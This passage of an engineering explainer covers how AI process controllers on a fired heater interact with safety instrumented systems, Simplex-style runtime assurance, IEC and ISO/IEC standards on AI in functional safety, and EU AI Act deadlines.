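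The request should arrive at a dedicated input that cannot change anything else in the SIS. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, incorrect information from the BPCS must not compromise safety. A false request on a heater meets that condition because it only shuts off the fuel, but it would compromise safety on a process that becomes dangerous when it stops suddenly.

If the link that carries the controller's shutdown request fails, the SIS should raise an alarm and keep operating on its own sensors. That is acceptable only while the plant takes no risk-reduction credit for the request. A plant that relied on the request for protection would have to treat a lost link as a failed protection.

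#### The cost in spurious trips

An AI controller that decides every 15 minutes and wrongly requests a trip once in 10,000 decisions causes about 3.5 unnecessary shutdowns a year. Waiting for two requests in a row helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because the data that misled the controller may still be there 15 minutes later.

Lundteigen's list also includes a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety instrumented function (SIF), so the AI's shutdown requests need a separate limit on the spurious trips they cause. Before connecting these requests to the shutdown system, the plant can log the shutdowns the AI would have requested. After a year with no false requests, the plant can be 95 percent confident only that the false request rate is below about three a year.

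The benefit may be small because the request uses the same logic solver and fuel valves as the other trips, so it can only make up for a sensor that failed to detect the danger. If the trip has a PFD of 0.001 and its flow sensors contribute 0.0003 of that, even a perfect AI request would leave a PFD of 0.0007. If 0.011 events a year reach the SIF, as in the analysis for an ordinary controller, the request would prevent about three accidents in a million years. One unnecessary restart a year would cancel that benefit if more than about three in a million restarts caused a fatal accident.

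An AI's shutdown request is more useful against hazards that no existing trip can detect. At Martinez, an AI that used the tube-metal readings could have requested a shutdown while both trips stayed inactive. However, a fixed limit on tube temperature could have done the same with far fewer false alarms. When an AI's requests repeatedly prove correct, the SIS often needs another sensor.

Where the danger develops slowly, the plant can give the operator a few minutes to cancel an AI's shutdown request before it reaches the SIS. This avoids many spurious trips and reduces protection only slightly, since the SIS's own trips are not delayed.

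### Runtime assurance

Aviation and robotics engineers face a similar problem with complex controllers, and often cannot switch the machine off. One of their solutions is *runtime assurance*, in which a simple monitor checks the complex controller and switches to a simple backup before the system becomes unsafe. The best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s.

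The monitor does not have to judge whether the AI's decisions are good. It only has to make sure that the backup can still recover. For a limit on low flow, that gives a simple rule:

takeover limit = safety limit + fastest fall in flow × (time between checks + time to recover)

Suppose the feed valve can cut the heater's flow by at most 2 cubic metres an hour each second. The monitor checks once a second, and the backup needs four seconds to stop the flow from falling. To keep the flow above 30, the backup has to take over at 30 + 2 × (1 + 4) = 40. A faster valve that can cut the flow by 5 each second would raise the takeover limit to 55, which is above the normal flow of 50, so the AI could never be in control. The calculation therefore needs the same change control as a trip limit.

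Runtime assurance resembles an SIS in that a small, verified program overrides a large, unverified one. In runtime assurance, the small program keeps the process running, and some designs return control to the AI once conditions improve, whereas an SIS stops the process until a person intervenes.

A Simplex monitor and a safety instrumented system (SIS) also protect against different faults. A Simplex monitor often shares sensors, a computer and valves with the controller it supervises. It works well when the controller issues a bad command based on good data. But if the monitor uses the same drifting measurement as the AI, it will wrongly calculate that the flow is safe and leave the AI in control. An SIS with its own sensor and valves can still shut the process down in that case.

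Runtime assurance for the heater therefore belongs in the BPCS, with an ordinary flow controller as the backup. Runtime assurance can reduce the number of demands on the SIS, and it may qualify as a BPCS layer if its parts are separate enough.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Myklebust and colleagues show how the architecture it suggests could put a trained model inside a SIF. Fixed logic restricts the model's output, and a supervisor can switch to a backup that brings the process to its safe state. For the heater, that backup would be the ordinary low-flow trip. The safety claim would depend on the backup, and the model could safely add only earlier trips. An AI outside the SIS can get those by sending it a trip request.

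### What the standards allow

#### The AI exclusion in IEC 61511

Clause 11.5.5.6 of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 excludes AI from only a narrow class of equipment. For SIL 1 and SIL 2 only, an owner may use a general-purpose programmable controller as an SIS logic solver without certifying it to IEC 61508, if there is enough evidence from *prior use*. At SIL 2, a formal assessment must confirm, among other conditions, that "the system does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration". The conditions for SIL 1 do not mention AI.

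The exclusion does not cover AI in the basic process control system (BPCS) or a logic solver that complies with IEC 61508. The heater's low-flow trip needs SIL 3, so its logic solver cannot qualify through prior use and must meet IEC 61508.

The exclusion is probably still in the 2016 edition. In its *Functional Safety Podcast*, Kenexis counts eleven conditions for SIL 2 under the same clause number. The 2003 list also has eleven, including the three that Kenexis names. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, so a designer who relies on the exclusion should check the wording of the current edition.

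IEC 61511 also lacks a process for building a learned safety function. Myklebust and colleagues list the extra stages such a process would need, including preparing the data, training and testing the model, watching for changes in its inputs, and deciding when to retrain it. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover these stages.

#### IEC 61508 and its revision

The current version of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the parent standard, dates from 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a short Analog Devices blog post, it classes AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1, and at SIL 1 it neither recommends AI nor advises against it. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, since a designer can still use the technique by giving reasons that the assessor accepts.

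The third edition will treat the subject differently. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of artificial intelligence as a "software technology class" among the main changes to Part 1. The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the software under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
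- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would provide the necessary safety.

The draft scope of Part 1 of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft scope of Part 3 also mentions class III software but does not explain how it could comply.

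A note in the draft of Part 1 allows SILs to apply to the *hardware* that runs any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor running a neural network that has no SIL. A buyer should ask whether the certificate covers the trained model.

Voting on the new Part 3 has closed, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. BSI says the TS 22440 series covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The third part of the TS 22440 series, which contains examples, was still an ISO/IEC committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The specification that class II software would need is not yet ready to use.

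#### Usage levels

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Indian adoption of the technical report, also sorts AI by what it does. The heater examples are added here:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the heater |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | AI in place of the SIS |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Diagnosis of a worn shut-off valve |
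| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps write the trip program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and cannot affect it | An energy report that nobody uses to run the heater |

Levels A and B each have two grades, depending on whether the function can make automated decisions. At level D, existing safety methods are enough for every technology class. At every other level, the report identifies no adequate methods for class III.

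Level C fits the heater's AI controller closely, because the report's example for that level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. An uncredited shutdown is therefore at level C, not level D. The report's example scheme also limits levels A to C to models that learn before they enter service, so a controller that keeps learning while it runs the heater would not fit it.

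#### AI outside a hydrogen shutdown system

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) shows how designers can keep AI outside a safety function. The system it describes is for transferring compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship. A conventional shutdown system closes the valves when its sensors detect hydrogen at the lower flammability limit, 4 percent in air. The AI is meant to warn operators earlier, so that they can slow the transfer or increase ventilation.

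In the first ten seconds of a leak, seven neural networks use readings from 29 sensors to estimate how fast hydrogen is escaping. A statistical model then forecasts the concentration around the room, with a range of uncertainty. Rule-based checks look for missing or frozen data, and a separate monitor flags conditions unlike those in the training data. The AI may recommend an action but cannot carry one out.

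The researchers trained and tested the models on 22 experiments in a 5.8-metre channel and ten computer simulations, not on a ship. When the forecast used the AI's own estimate of the leak, its average error was about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen. That is a large error for a system that would have to act at 4 percent, although the average includes much higher concentrations, so errors near the limit may be smaller. Flehmig and colleagues state that data-driven models cannot yet achieve the low failure rates that safety-related systems require.

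They classify their AI as level D, based on their own interpretation of the technical report. This is debatable, because the warning is meant to avoid emergency shutdowns and so lowers the demand rate, which is the report's example of level C. An operator who trusts a reassuring forecast might also delay a manual shutdown. The automatic trip would still work, so the classification matters more for how much analysis the AI needs than for whether the design is sensible.

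The AI also receives copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings. This is acceptable as long as the plant does not count the AI's warnings as a protection layer, since a fault in those sensors could cause both the AI and the shutdown system to miss a leak.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components. Those duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that it postponed many of them. There are now two dates:

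- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act. Myklebust and colleagues quote the entry for safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A gas supply company could come under it, while a refinery heater probably would not.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under the EU safety laws in section A of Annex I, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. VdA, a law firm, confirms that this date covers AI that is a safety component of such a product.

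A fired heater is more likely to count as pressure equipment than as machinery, and the Pressure Equipment Directive is one of the laws in section A of the original Act. An AI that replaced the heater's SIS could therefore become high-risk in August 2028 if the equipment also needs assessment by an outside body. It is less clear whether an AI controller with a separate SIS behind it would be high-risk. The 2024 text counted components whose failure endangers people as safety components, so an uncredited shutdown is not necessarily exempt.

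The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, quality management and human oversight. A person must be able to stop the AI in a safe state. On a heater, stopping the AI program is not enough, because the burners may stay lit with the valves where the AI left them. A manual trip that bypasses the AI would better serve the purpose of this requirement.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". This could affect compressors and other machines around the heater. Tech Jack Solutions reported that the provisional deal on the AI Omnibus would move AI-enabled machinery to section B of Annex I, where machinery law is the primary law. The report predates the final text, so manufacturers should check the published version before deciding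 which rules to follow.

Neither law requires a plant to have an SIS that is independent of its AI controller.
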